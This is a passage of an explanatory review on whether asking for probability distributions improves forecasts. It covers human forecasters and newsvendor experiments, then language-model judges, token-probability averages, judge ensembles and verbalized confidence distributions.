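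When a forecaster's histogram and point forecast disagreed, the histogram was usually the weaker of the two. In surveys from the first quarter of the target year, histograms that agreed with the point forecast had ranked probability scores about 35% lower (better) for growth and 57% lower for inflation than those that didn't. The accuracy of the point forecasts depended much less on whether the two agreed.

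An earlier paper, *Probability Distributions or Point Predictions?* (Clements, 2012), found other problems with the histograms. As a year goes on, forecasters should rely more on recent data and less on their prior expectations. Their point forecasts followed this pattern, but their histogram means mostly did not. About half of the forecasters also failed at least one test of their histograms' calibration. These problems may arise because many forecasters combine several models with their own judgment to arrive at a number, and do not have a single system that produces both a number and a distribution.

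There is a strong case for asking economists for both point forecasts and histograms, since point forecasts don't convey risk. But we can't tell from these surveys how the format affects accuracy, because everyone answers both questions. Point forecasts are also often a main part of a forecaster's job, while she may produce the histogram only for the survey.

### A narrow distribution as a sign of accuracy

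A distribution can also help an analyst decide whom to trust. Rothschild (2012), in *Expectations*, asked 249 people to estimate quantities such as the calories in fast food, gas prices and movie receipts. Everyone first gave a best guess. Then 120 of them, chosen at random, spread 100 units of probability over up to nine bins centered on their guess. The other 129 rated their confidence on a four-point scale and separately stated the lower and upper ends of an 80% range.

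Rothschild ranked the answers to each question by confidence and by error, on a scale from 0 to 1. If confidence and error were unrelated, the slope between the two rankings would be zero.

| Measure of confidence | Slope between people answering the same question | Slope between one person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the distribution | 0.231 | 0.260 |
| Width of the stated range | 0.151 | 0.233 |
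| Stated confidence | 0.035 (not significant) | 0.103 |

A slope of 0.231 means that the person with the narrowest distribution would on average rank at about 0.38 for error, and the person with the widest at about 0.62. Spread is therefore a useful but weak guide to error, since it explained only about 5% of the differences in error rank. An analyst could learn almost nothing from stated confidence about which person to believe, and only a little about which of one person's answers to trust.

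The advantage over stated ranges is uncertain. Both slopes in the table's middle column have a standard error of 0.040, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance. People who filled in bins also took an average of 13.1 minutes for five questions, compared with 7.6 for the others.

Filling in bins did not make people's ranges better calibrated. The 80% ranges computed from the bins contained the truth 58% of the time, compared with 60% for the ranges people stated directly. This result differs from those of the SPIES experiments, perhaps because Rothschild's bins surrounded each person's guess. When someone put more than half the probability in one bin, the program also divided that bin into smaller ones, which would tend to narrow the computed range.

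The means computed from the distributions, however, seemed somewhat better than the guesses. The best combination of the two gave about 68% of the weight to the mean, with a standard error of 22 percentage points. Rothschild suggests that people may ignore a long tail when they guess. But everyone filled in the bins after guessing, so the gain could also have come from a second chance to think. Rothschild randomized what people did after the guess, but not the order of the guess and the distribution.

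### Giving more weight to confident people

If people with narrow distributions tend to be more accurate, an analyst can give them more influence. Rothschild weighted each person's derived mean by the inverse of the variance:

Weight = (1 / variance) / sum of (1 / variance) over all respondents

Suppose three people's forecasts have means of 100, 120 and 150, with standard deviations of 10, 20 and 40. Weighting each mean by the inverse of its variance gives weights in the ratio 16:4:1 and a combined forecast of 106, compared with a simple average of 123. This formula is risky because someone whose distribution is a quarter as wide as another person's gets sixteen times the weight, whether or not she has any reason to be so sure.

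Rothschild compared these weighted forecasts with the median of the stated guesses. For calories, the weighted forecasts explained 88% of the variation in the true answers, while the median explained 59%. For concert tickets, gas prices, movie receipts and unemployment, the two differed by at most four percentage points. Each category had only nine or ten questions, and Rothschild chose the strength of the weights for these figures after seeing which worked best. Most of the support for the paper's general claim that such weighting improves forecasts therefore comes from the calorie questions.

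The Classical Model uses the same information more safely. It also gives more weight to experts with narrow distributions, but only if their ranges contain the truth often enough on test questions. If respondents are untrained and there are no test questions, an analyst could cap any one person's weight.

### Stock orders

The best stock order is a percentile of demand, so it usually depends on both the average demand and how uncertain demand is. Suppose demand has a bell-shaped distribution with an average of 100 units and a standard deviation of 30. The table shows the best order and the order a manager would place if they believed the standard deviation was only 15.

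| | Best order | Overconfident manager's order |
|---|---|---|
| A lost sale costs four times as much as an unsold item | 125 | 113 |
| An unsold item costs four times as much as a lost sale | 75 | 87 |

The manager knows the average and uses the right percentile, but her orders are too close to the average in both cases. *The overconfident newsvendor* (2017) derives the same pattern from a general model, in which overconfident people order too much when profits are low.

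In *Overconfidence in Newsvendor Orders*, Ren and Croson (2013) tested this link in two experiments. They first measured how precisely people thought they knew demand, and found that overprecision explained almost a third of the ordering mistakes. Because that result is a correlation, they then randomly assigned some participants to a technique that reduces overprecision. Those participants were less overprecise than a control group, and their orders were less biased.

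This is some of the best evidence that correcting overprecision improves decisions as well as scores. It also shows why the width of a distribution matters even to someone who never looks at a range, since an order derived from a distribution is only as good as that distribution.

### Forecasting platforms

Sites such as Metaculus collect distributions for many questions about dates and quantities, and the answers eventually become known. Their data are useful for studying calibration, but can't show how much asking for a distribution improves accuracy, because there is no comparison group that gives only a number. A good record could also come from practice, feedback or seeing what other forecasters think.

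Nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomized the format on such a platform, though one would be easy to run. For each new question, the site could ask a random half of its forecasters for a median and the other half for a distribution, before showing them anyone else's forecast. Comparing the stated medians with those derived from the distributions would show whether giving a distribution made individuals more accurate. The site could then compare the median of the stated medians with the median of the pooled distributions, which would show how much of the panels' gain in the Classical Model studies depended on having distributions.

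## Is the average of a language model's token probabilities better than its top answer?

The average is usually better when a model scores texts one at a time and gives each score immediately. In tests of this kind, comparing averages identified the better of two texts more often than comparing top answers did, mainly because the averages broke ties. The advantage shrinks when the model writes out its reasoning first.

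With people, an analyst has to ask for a distribution, and asking may change the answer. A language model produces one whenever it writes. Before each token (a word, a number or a piece of either), it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An analyst who can see these token probabilities can take the top answer or an average from the same output, so any difference in accuracy comes from the choice of summary alone. Experiments on people can rarely isolate that. (A model can also write out a distribution as part of its answer, which is a different procedure.)

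### From nine probabilities to one score

Developers often use a language model as a judge, for example to score chatbot answers. Suppose a judge rates two answers from 1 to 9, with these invented probabilities:

| Score | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 5% | 30% | 50% | 13% | 2% | 6.77 |
| Answer B | 2% | 10% | 50% | 30% | 8% | 7.32 |

If the model always writes its most probable token, both answers get a 7. Their medians and rounded averages are also 7. B has a higher average before rounding, because it is more likely to get an 8 or 9 and less likely to get a 5 or 6.

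Some probability usually goes to tokens that aren't scores, so the analyst divides by the total for the scores:

Average score = sum of (score × its probability) / sum of the probabilities of all scores

### The average mostly breaks ties

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) ran the main test in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. The judges were GPT-4o and three much smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B. Each judge scored texts one at a time, scored two together, or picked the better of two, with and without first writing a short explanation. The texts came from two benchmarks with human verdicts. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs of answers, and for MT-Bench the researchers measured accuracy on the 1,132 pairs where the human judges were unanimous. A correct choice earned one point and a tie half a point.

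The average was more accurate than the top answer in 92 of 120 comparisons. Many reuse the same models and texts, so they are weaker evidence than 120 independent tests. The table shows the results for two judges that scored each text alone, without an explanation. Squared error is in parentheses, and lower is better.

| Summary | GPT-4o, RewardBench | GPT-4o, MT-Bench | Llama, RewardBench | Llama, MT-Bench |
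|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top score | 84.0% (0.118) | 80.5% (0.145) | 72.2% (0.192) | 71.9% (0.142) |
| Median | 84.6% (0.112) | 80.2% (0.142) | 73.6% (0.191) | 73.9% (0.142) |
| Average, rounded | 85.2% (0.109) | 80.2% (0.146) | 75.0% (0.186) | 75.0% (0.145) |
| Average | 88.0% (0.102) | 83.2% (0.097) | 79.3% (0.155) | 81.5% (0.104) |
| Risk-averse average | 88.4% (0.100) | 83.4% (0.096) | 79.9% (0.152) | 81.4% (0.102) |

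Almost all of the average's gain in accuracy comes from breaking ties. On RewardBench, the top scores were equal for 17% of pairs with GPT-4o and 35% with Llama. The average chose correctly in 72% and 69% of those pairs, compared with the 50% that a tie would have scored. That adds about 0.17 × 22 = 3.7 points for GPT-4o and 0.35 × 19 = 6.7 points for Llama, close to the full gains of 4.0 and 7.1. When the top scores differed, the two methods were about equally accurate.

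The median and the rounded average are whole numbers, so they also tie often. They did only a little better than the top score. The risk-averse average subtracts a measure of how far below the average the score might fall. It was more accurate than the plain average in three of the four columns, by at most 0.6 points.

Another reason the average has lower squared error is that it can give a result close to a tie when the gap is small compared with the spread, while a comparison of top scores can only give a win, a loss or a tie. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) makes a similar point about judges that answer yes or no. Their verdicts leave many answers tied, and the probability of "yes" ranks those answers more finely.

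A finer scale should also reduce ties. When Wang and colleagues switched from 9 to 99 possible scores, GPT-4o's rounded averages tied in 3% of RewardBench pairs, down from 16%, and the accuracy of the averages rose to 86.5%. But the most probable score became less accurate (81.7%) and still tied in 20% of pairs, probably partly because GPT-4o tends to choose round numbers. In one version of the test, it gave multiples of 5 an average probability of 3.6% each, and the numbers next to them only 0.2% each.

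Taking the average helped less when GPT-4o saw both texts at once. When the model gave no explanation, the average raised RewardBench accuracy from 87.4% to 87.6% if the model scored the two texts together, and from 89.7% to 90.5% if it chose between them. When a judge ranked a longer list, the top answer was more accurate in six of nine comparisons and the average in two, although the average had the lower squared error in all nine. The paper says the average does better at ranking longer lists, which its squared errors support but its accuracy results don't.

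Using token probabilities can also reduce the effect of the order in which a judge sees two texts. Suppose a judge gives text A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first, but only 40% when it comes second. Counting the top answers gives a tie, while averaging the probabilities gives A 65%. In one test with Llama, averaging the probabilities from the two orders before taking the top answer raised accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%.

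### Written reasoning narrows the distribution

When the judges explained themselves before scoring, their distributions became narrower. On the nine-point scale, the typical standard deviation on RewardBench fell from 0.82 to 0.31 points for GPT-4o and from 0.81 to 0.48 for Llama. The average then had less to add:

| Judge, scoring one text at a time on RewardBench | Top score, no explanation | Average, no explanation | Top score, after explanation | Average, after explanation |
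|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 85.1% | 87.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 69.6% | 72.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7% | 72.1% | 60.4% | 63.8% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0% | 75.2% | 64.3% | 64.6% |

Across the four judges, the average's advantage fell from 7.4 points to 2.3. It almost vanished for Prometheus but not for the others.

The narrowing follows from how a model writes. Before the model has written anything, the probability of a score combines every explanation it might give:

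Probability of a score = sum over explanations of (probability of the explanation × probability of the score after it)

Suppose half of the possible explanations praise a text and lead to an 8, while the other half point out a flaw and lead to a 6. The average over all the explanations is 7. But once the model has written an explanation that praises the text, it puts nearly all the probability on 8. The score token's probabilities no longer reflect the uncertainty about which explanation the model would write.

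An analyst could recover some of that uncertainty by having the model write several explanations and averaging the resulting scores. Wang and colleagues did not test this. They used only one explanation, which the model wrote by always choosing its most probable next token.

*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) had the same problem. The researchers wanted to use token probabilities to check whether judges had nearly given a verdict of "conflicting" evidence. But the judges wrote their reasons before the verdict, so the verdict token only repeated a decision already present in the text. A low probability for "conflicting" at that point doesn't show that it was never a serious possibility.

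Explanations can still help, and the smaller judges often needed them to choose between two texts. Using the average, Prometheus was right on 75.4% of MT-Bench pairs after an explanation but only 33.4% without one. Wang and colleagues also tried only one explanation prompt in each setting, which asked for a brief explanation.

All four judges date from 2024, and none is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. There is little evidence on newer models. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (Licht, 2025) asked models including Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Qwen 3 Omni to rate how emotionally aroused speakers sounded and looked in videos. Turning on a model's "thinking" mode pushed the probability of the chosen score to about 1.0. This makes the average nearly the same as the top score, so averaging can't help much. No study appears to have compared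 the accuracy of averages and top answers across the reasoning models of 2026, but a single answer from such a model probably leaves little to average.

### Combining several judges

In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) tested newer but still small judge models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters. They measured rank correlation with human scores, which is 1 if the judge and humans put the texts in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The judge's average score ("soft" scoring) gave a higher correlation than its most probable score ("hard" scoring) in most of the runs where they could calculate the correlation. Each of the five score ranges, from 1–3 to 1–100, did best in at least one of the 30 combinations of dataset and model.

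They then asked whether six judges' full distributions contain more information than six averages. A judge that splits its probability equally between 1 and 3 has an average of 2, and so does a judge that is certain of 2. Anyone who combines only the averages treats these judges alike. The JudgeMoE program uses human-scored examples to learn how much weight each judge should get on each text, and then multiplies the distributions:

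Pooled probability of a score ∝ product over judges of (judge's probability)^(weight / 0.7)

The symbol ∝ means that the analyst rescales the results to add up to 100%. Multiplying favors scores that the judges agree are likely, but if one judge with substantial weight gives a score almost no probability, its pooled probability will also be close to zero. Cooke's method for expert panels avoids this problem by averaging probabilities instead.

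| Method | Average rank correlation over ten conditions |
|---|---|
| Six distributions multiplied with equal weights | 0.304 |
| Best single judge in each condition | 0.341 |
| Six distributions with fixed weights, based on the judges' errors | 0.341 |
| JudgeMoE | 0.383 |

Each condition is a dataset paired with a score range. JudgeMoE's gain of 0.079 over equal weights is unlikely to be due to chance, but its leads over the other two methods could be. Liu and colleagues later added six conditions without changing the method. Across all 16, JudgeMoE beat the best single judge in 12, by an average of 0.039. They picked the best judge in each condition with hindsight, which made the comparison harder for JudgeMoE. But JudgeMoE also had an advantage, because it learned from human scores and the individual judges did not.

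The full distributions may account for little of the gain. The program reached a correlation of 0.263 when it received only the six top scores, 0.310 with only the averages, and 0.367 with both. Adding other summaries of the probabilities raised the correlation to 0.378, an increase small enough to be due to chance. An analyst who records each judge's average and top score would therefore have most of the useful information.

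The exceptions are instructive:

- On TopicalChat, a set of conversations, the pool with fixed weights did best on both scales, and JudgeMoE also fell behind the best single judge. The judges' errors there had correlations of 0.87 and 0.95, so even the best pool was only slightly ahead of the best judge.
- On translations scored from 1 to 5, JudgeMoE managed only 0.038, against 0.141 for the best judge. Keeping two judges and retraining raised it to 0.165.
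- COMET, a specialized measure of translation quality, reached 0.433 alone on the 1–10 scale. Adding it to a pool of three judges lowered JudgeMoE's result from 0.247 to 0.162.
- In four conditions where Liu and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, it averaged 0.571 and JudgeMoE 0.497. JudgeMoE won only one of the four.

### Predicting quantities

The same choice of summary arises when a model predicts a number. In *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs*, Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) proposed choosing the summary that suits the error measure. In their example, a model predicting a review's star rating gives 1 star a probability of 30%, 3 stars 30% and 5 stars 40%. The top answer, 5 stars, has an expected absolute error of 0.3 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.8 stars. The median, 3 stars, has an expected absolute error of 0.3 × 2 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 stars.

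They tested this on three sizes of Google's PaLM-2, computing each summary from 16 sampled answers per question. For sentence similarity, rated from 0 to 5, they used the mean and measured the square root of the average squared error. For star ratings, they used the median and measured average absolute error.

| Model size | Similarity, usual answer | Similarity, mean | Stars, usual answer | Stars, median |
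|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 1.078 | 1.028 | 0.495 | 0.474 |
| Middle | 0.685 | 0.649 | 0.301 | 0.285 |
| Largest | 0.628 | 0.610 | 0.294 | 0.291 |

Estimates derived from the model's probability distribution had 1% to 5% less error than the usual answer, found by taking the most probable token at each step. The gains were smallest for the largest model. Lukasik and colleagues noticed that larger models sometimes had more concentrated distributions, which would leave less to gain.

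The mean helped more with ranking sentence pairs. On a ranking measure where 1 is perfect, it raised the largest model's score from 0.905 to 0.961. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding about ties, since the mean can separate items that share a top answer even when it barely changes the size of the errors.

These results depended on giving extra weight to the more probable answers before computing the summaries, which Lukasik and colleagues did because the model's distribution was imperfect. In a separate test on the largest FLAN-T5 model, they computed the mean from the probabilities of 11 evenly spaced values instead of from sampled answers. This gave an error of 0.741, slightly worse than the usual answer's 0.713, while the mean of sampled answers had an error of 0.676.

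*RELISH* (2026) points out that drawing many answers, or scoring many candidate values, takes more computation for each prediction. *TRACT* (2025) notes that averaging can still leave large errors in a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way, because that training rewards only the exact number and ignores how close a wrong number is. The remedy is to train the model so that its average has a low squared error. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) extends the choice of summary to answers with more structure than a single number, and reports that this gives better results than other ways of selecting an answer.

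A developer can also train a model to output percentiles directly. In *Quantile Regression with Large Language Models for Price Prediction*, Vedula, Dhyani and colleagues (2025) replaced the part of Mistral-7B that chooses words with one that outputs 200 percentiles of a price. They trained the model with unequal penalties for high and low guesses, like those Eyting and Schmidt used with people. They then took the median as their estimate and compared it with the estimate from a version trained to output a single price.

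| Items | Average percentage error, single price | Average percentage error, median of the percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon products | 20.8% | 16.9% |
| Used cars | 9.8% | 6.3% |
| Boats | 24.0% | 21.2% |

These gains are much larger than those from averaging PaLM-2's answers. Vedula and colleagues suggest two reasons. The penalty for the median is less sensitive to extreme prices than the squared error used to train the single-price model, and learning the other percentiles may make the median estimate more stable. Their main comparison can't separate these effects because it doesn't include a model trained to predict only the median. If such a model did just as well, learning the rest of the distribution would not have improved the point estimate.

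The percentiles were also fairly well calibrated. On average, the share of prices below each one was within 4 to 8 percentage points of the intended share. But training for percentiles didn't guarantee accuracy. A smaller model, Phi-3B, missed car prices by 53%. The study changed the models, so it doesn't show that asking an existing model for a distribution would improve its estimates.

### Can the analyst trust the probabilities?

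Some companies don't reveal token probabilities, and others reveal only the top few. Wang and colleagues could see only the 20 most probable tokens from GPT-4o. That is enough for a scale of 1 to 9, but on the 99-point scale, when the model gave a score without first writing an explanation, the visible scores accounted for only about 88% to 90% of the probability.

An analyst without access to the token probabilities can ask for the score many times and average the answers. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, the average of 16 answers will typically be off by 0.8/√16 = 0.2 points. The estimated gap between two texts' scores will typically be off by about 0.28, which is half the gap between answers A and B in the opening example. Sampling can therefore miss slight preferences unless the analyst collects many more answers.

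Numbers with several digits cause a less obvious problem. Many models write 85 as two tokens, "8" and "5". *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a check on a judge that scored texts from 0 to 100. Reading only the first token would have turned 85 into 8, and the next step of the analysis would have rejected every text for a low score without showing an error. The probability of 85 is the probability of "8" multiplied by the probability of "5" after it. Licht avoided the problem by using a scale of 1 to 9, since most of the models have no single token for "10".

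The first token may also not be an answer. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) found that three Qwen3 judges began with something other than a verdict for 12% to 49% of pairs of texts. When the researchers read a verdict from the first token anyway, it mostly reflected which text came first. Swapping the texts reversed the verdict in 89.7% of these cases, compared with 47.5% when the judge wrote its answer normally. Overall accuracy changed by less than one point in seven of ten conditions, so someone who checked only accuracy could miss the problem.

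Even when read correctly, a model's probabilities may not be calibrated. Lukasik and colleagues justify using them because models first learn to predict text under a strictly proper scoring rule, which rewards matching the true frequencies. Later training usually rewards good answers instead, so it can distort the probabilities without making the top answer any worse. *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026) describes models whose predictions collapse onto one label. An analyst can spot this collapse by counting how often each answer appears. A small correction, fitted to examples without known answers, can then show whether the model had useful information that its top answers did not reflect.

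The spread of a model judge's scores is also only weakly correlated with disagreement among human judges. On MT-Bench, the correlation was between 0.19 and 0.27 for GPT-4o, depending on the setting, and between −0.04 and 0.24 for Llama. Averages can still rank texts well when the probabilities are somewhat wrong, because a distortion that affects every text in the same way mostly preserves their order. Ranges and tail probabilities are more sensitive to such errors, so an analyst who wants either should first test the model's probabilities on questions with known answers.

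## Does asking a language model to write out a distribution improve its answers?

When a language model divides 100% among the possible answers to a question, its confidence in its top answer becomes much more accurate, but that answer is right about as often as before. The benefit is largest on hard questions and has not appeared in mathematics. Asking for several weighted guesses at a single probability has often increased errors. For numerical quantities, no published experiment appears to have compared asking for a distribution with asking for the quantity directly.

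A verbalized distribution is one that the model writes out as part of its answer. Unlike an average of token probabilities, users can get it even when a company hides those probabilities. But asking for a distribution can change how the model reasons, so any difference in accuracy may come from the reasoning as well as from the summary.

### Three requests that look alike

The answers in this table are invented.

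| What the analyst asks for | What the answer looks like | What the analyst can compute |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities over possible answers | Cause of the rash: penicillin 55%, ibuprofen 25%, something else 20% | The likeliest answer and the chance that it is right |
| A distribution over a numerical quantity | Rain next month: 5th percentile 20 mm, median 45 mm, 95th percentile 85 mm | A mean, range or tail probability |
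| Several weighted guesses at one probability | Chance of rain tomorrow: 20% (weight 0.3), 60% (weight 0.7) | One probability |

The weighted guesses look the most thorough, but for a single yes-or-no event they add nothing if the model is consistent. Suppose it thinks a storm has a 70% chance of arriving, and that rain has a 60% chance if it does and a 20% chance if it doesn't. The chance of rain is then

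0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%

A consistent model would also give 48% if asked directly. The spread of the guesses doesn't affect the expected Brier score, because the score uses only the single probability reported.

The spread matters only for other questions, such as how much the forecast might change after news of the storm, or how likely two events are to happen together when both depend on the same unknown. If the storm would affect two towns in the same way, and their weather is otherwise unrelated, the chance of rain in both is 0.7 × 0.6² + 0.3 × 0.2² = 26%, while squaring each town's overall 48% chance gives 23%.

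Real models are not perfectly consistent, so averaging several guesses could still reduce some of the errors, as it can when one person guesses twice. Asking for probabilities over the possible answers could also help an inconsistent model. A consistent model would give penicillin 55% whether or not it had to list the alternatives, so if listing them changes the number, the model was inconsistent.

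### Dividing 100% between the possible answers

*Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) compares three prompts, each with an instruction to reason step by step before answering.

- One asked for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1.
- One asked for the two best guesses, each with the probability that it was correct.
- One asked for the possible answers with a confidence for each, and the total had to be 1. For questions without answer options, the list had to include "None of the above".

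With the second and third prompts, the answer with the highest probability counted as the model's choice. The questions came from five tests. MedQA and MedXpertQA, which cover medicine, and MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects, are multiple choice. HotpotQA, where questions require combining several facts, and MedCaseReasoning, where the answers are diagnoses, are open-ended. The table shows Brier scores for the model's confidence in its chosen answer. Lower scores are better.

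| Model | Questions | One stated confidence | Two best guesses | Full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Multiple choice | 0.426 | 0.392 | 0.247 |
| Qwen3-30B | Multiple choice | 0.323 | 0.314 | 0.199 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Multiple choice | 0.264 | 0.225 | 0.178 |
| GPT-4.1 | Multiple choice | 0.263 | 0.197 | 0.163 |
| Qwen3-4B | Open-ended | 0.609 | 0.539 | 0.333 |
| Qwen3-30B | Open-ended | 0.512 | 0.468 | 0.304 |
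| DeepSeek-V3 | Open-ended | 0.301 | 0.284 | 0.215 |
| GPT-4.1 | Open-ended | 0.288 | 0.240 | 0.210 |

Asking for a distribution gave the best score in every row but hardly improved the answers. GPT-4.1 got 72.0% of the multiple-choice questions right with one stated confidence, 71.3% with two guesses and 71.4% with a distribution. Across the eight rows, switching from a stated confidence to a distribution changed accuracy by between −1.0 and +2.1 percentage points. Similarly, when people filled in bins, their ranges changed but their best guesses stayed about as accurate as before.

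The separate results for GPT-4.1 show where the gain came from. The last column is a baseline computed from the paper's figures. It gives the score for assigning every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's accuracy on that test.

| Test | Answers right | One stated confidence | Two best guesses | Full distribution | Same confidence for every answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 94% | 0.059 | 0.052 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
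| MMLU-Pro | 80% | 0.172 | 0.141 | 0.124 | 0.159 |
| MedXpertQA | 40% | 0.559 | 0.399 | 0.309 | 0.240 |

Most of the improvement came from MedXpertQA, where GPT-4.1's stated confidence had a calibration error of 56 percentage points. That suggests the model was about 98% confident on average while getting 42% of the questions right. Asking for a distribution cut the error to 29 points, which was still much worse than the yardstick.

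On MedQA, models showed little overconfidence, and asking for a distribution sometimes lowered their confidence too much. DeepSeek-V3's calibration error, for example, rose from 3 points to 10. This fits *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore et al., 2026), which found that models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tests, but underconfident on easy ones. A request that lowers confidence will improve calibration when a model is overconfident and worsen it when the model is already underconfident.

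Besides lowering GPT-4.1's stated confidence, asking for a distribution made that confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. If we pick one right and one wrong answer at random from the multiple-choice tests, the chance that the model had more confidence in the right one rose from 65% to 76%. This matters to anyone who uses the model's confidence to decide which answers to check. Correcting the stated confidences with a formula fitted to past questions would also improve calibration, but it could improve this ranking only by reversing the order of some answers. Wang, Ma and Liu did not compare their method with such a correction, so we can't tell how much of the gain in Brier score it would match.

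They did compare the distribution with token probabilities for some models. One method is to ask the model whether its own answer is true and use the probability of the token "True". With Mistral-3.2-24B, this method scored better than the distribution on MedQA (0.147 against 0.155) and MMLU-Pro (0.196 against 0.209), but much worse on MedXpertQA (0.520 against 0.390).

GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, gained less than the other models. Its average Brier score over the five tests fell from 0.192 to 0.160, and almost 90% of that drop came from MedXpertQA. The leading models of late 2026 may gain even less on questions that are easy for them, but nobody appears to have published the comparison.

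### Is it the list or the total?

Wang, Ma and Liu changed one part of the models' prompt at a time to separate the effect of listing the possibilities from the effect of making their probabilities add up to 100%. Experiments on people have not separated these effects. The table again shows Brier scores.

| Request | GPT-4.1, multiple choice | GPT-4.1, open-ended | Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | Qwen3-4B, open-ended |
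|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stated confidence | 0.263 | 0.288 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| All possible answers, no required total | 0.236 | 0.233 | 0.393 | 0.421 |
| The same, rescaled to 100% by the analyst | 0.159 | 0.223 | 0.199 | 0.306 |
| Full distribution, total required | 0.163 | 0.210 | 0.247 | 0.333 |
| Full distribution without "None of the above" | not applicable | 0.226 | not applicable | 0.476 |

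On multiple-choice questions, listing every option improved GPT-4.1's score by 0.027, and requiring the probabilities to total 100% improved it by another 0.073. On open-ended questions, listing helped more, adding 0.055 compared with 0.023 from the required total. This makes sense because a multiple-choice question already shows the alternatives, while for an open-ended question the model has to generate them.

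A "none of the above" option matters because a model rarely lists every possible answer. Without it, the model has to divide the whole 100% between the few answers it has listed, which worsened the smaller model's results the most.

Rescaling by the analyst worked about as well as having the model do the arithmetic, and often better. Rescaling can't change which answer ranks first, but it made confidence less useful for telling right open-ended answers from wrong ones. For GPT-4.1, the chance that a right answer was given higher confidence than a wrong one was 67% after rescaling and 72% when the model produced the total itself. Wang, Ma and Liu also found that rescaling did better than the full prompt only on the hardest tests.

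Two other checks suggest that writing out a distribution helps on multiple-choice questions because the probabilities must add up to a fixed total. On MMLU-Pro, asking Qwen3-4B for four guesses instead of two did not improve its score, and asking for a guess on every option improved it only from 0.236 to 0.231 (lower is better), while asking for a distribution gave 0.174. A longer prompt with detailed advice on weighing uncertainties also did not help.

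A model uses more computation to write out a distribution than a single answer because the distribution is longer. But when the researchers sampled each MMLU-Pro question up to 16 times and combined the results, asking for a distribution matched the best Brier score of the strongest competing method with only about a sixth of the computation.

### Training narrows the difference

A developer can also train a model to state better confidences. Wang, Ma and Liu used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and learns to favor those that earn a higher reward. The reward, which comes from earlier work by Damani and colleagues, was

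Reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the chosen answer has a chance p of being right and the model reports a confidence c, then

Expected reward = p − (c − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (c − p)²

The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting the true chance that it is right. A distribution that did not add up to 100% earned −1.

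After training, Qwen3-4B still scored best when asked for a distribution. On the multiple-choice tests, it scored 0.228 with a distribution, 0.283 with two guesses and 0.340 with one stated confidence (lower is better). On the open-ended tests, the scores were 0.189, 0.213 and 0.289. Training gave the model some of the benefit that asking for a distribution had provided, so the distribution's advantage over a stated confidence shrank from 0.179 to 0.112 on multiple-choice questions and from 0.276 to 0.100 on open-ended ones.

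This reward grades only the top answer, so the rest of the distribution can still be poor. Wang, Ma and Liu graded Qwen3-4B's whole distributions with a version of the Brier score that sums the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. It runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better. On MedXpertQA the model scored 1.190 before training and 1.124 afterward. Giving each of n options the same probability always scores 1 − 1/n, which is below 1, so the model would have done better on this test by dividing its probability equally. An analyst who needs the probability of the second or third option should therefore check the full distribution separately.

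### Mathematics is an exception

To write out a distribution, a model has to think of alternative answers. This can be hard in mathematics, where a chain of steps usually leads to one result, and a model that doubts a step may not have another answer to offer. On olympiad problems, Qwen3-4B's accuracy was 73.4% when it was asked for one answer and a confidence, but 67.0% when it was asked for a distribution. Its Brier score also worsened, from 0.240 to 0.298. After training on mathematics problems, the two prompts gave about the same accuracy and the distribution had the better Brier score, but most users can't retrain a model.

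In *Probability Is Not Enough*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the same three prompts on a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, with problems from four mathematics contests. The results are averages over the contests.

| Prompt | Answers right | Calibration error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning, no confidence requested | 57.5% | not applicable |
| One stated confidence | 51.5% | 40.2 |
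| Two best guesses | 44.9% | 32.1 |
| Full distribution | 49.1% | 32.4 |

Every request for confidence reduced accuracy, and asking for a distribution lowered it by more than eight points compared with ordinary reasoning. The distribution was better calibrated than a single stated confidence but no better than two guesses, and a calibration error of 32 points is too large for the confidence to be much use as a probability.

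Li and colleagues recommend leaving the prompt unchanged and estimating confidence from the finished solution. They run two other models over the text and count the tokens where the models' next-token predictions differ sharply. The more such tokens a solution has, the less likely it is to be right. Confidence estimates based on this count had calibration errors of 9 to 13 points on the four contests, and the method didn't change any answers.

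### Five guesses at one probability

In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) tested the third request with 31,672 planned evaluation units, each consisting of one question asked under one condition and in one response format. The model gave either a single number (the direct format) or five estimates with weights that had to add up to 1, from which Jhang calculated a weighted average.

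In one question, GPT-6.1 Sol had to estimate the probability that Tomasz, who spends his weekends watching birds, both drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. Its direct answer was 2%. When asked for a distribution, it gave estimates of 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, for a weighted average of 1.925%. A consistent model should give nearly the same answer both ways, as this one did.

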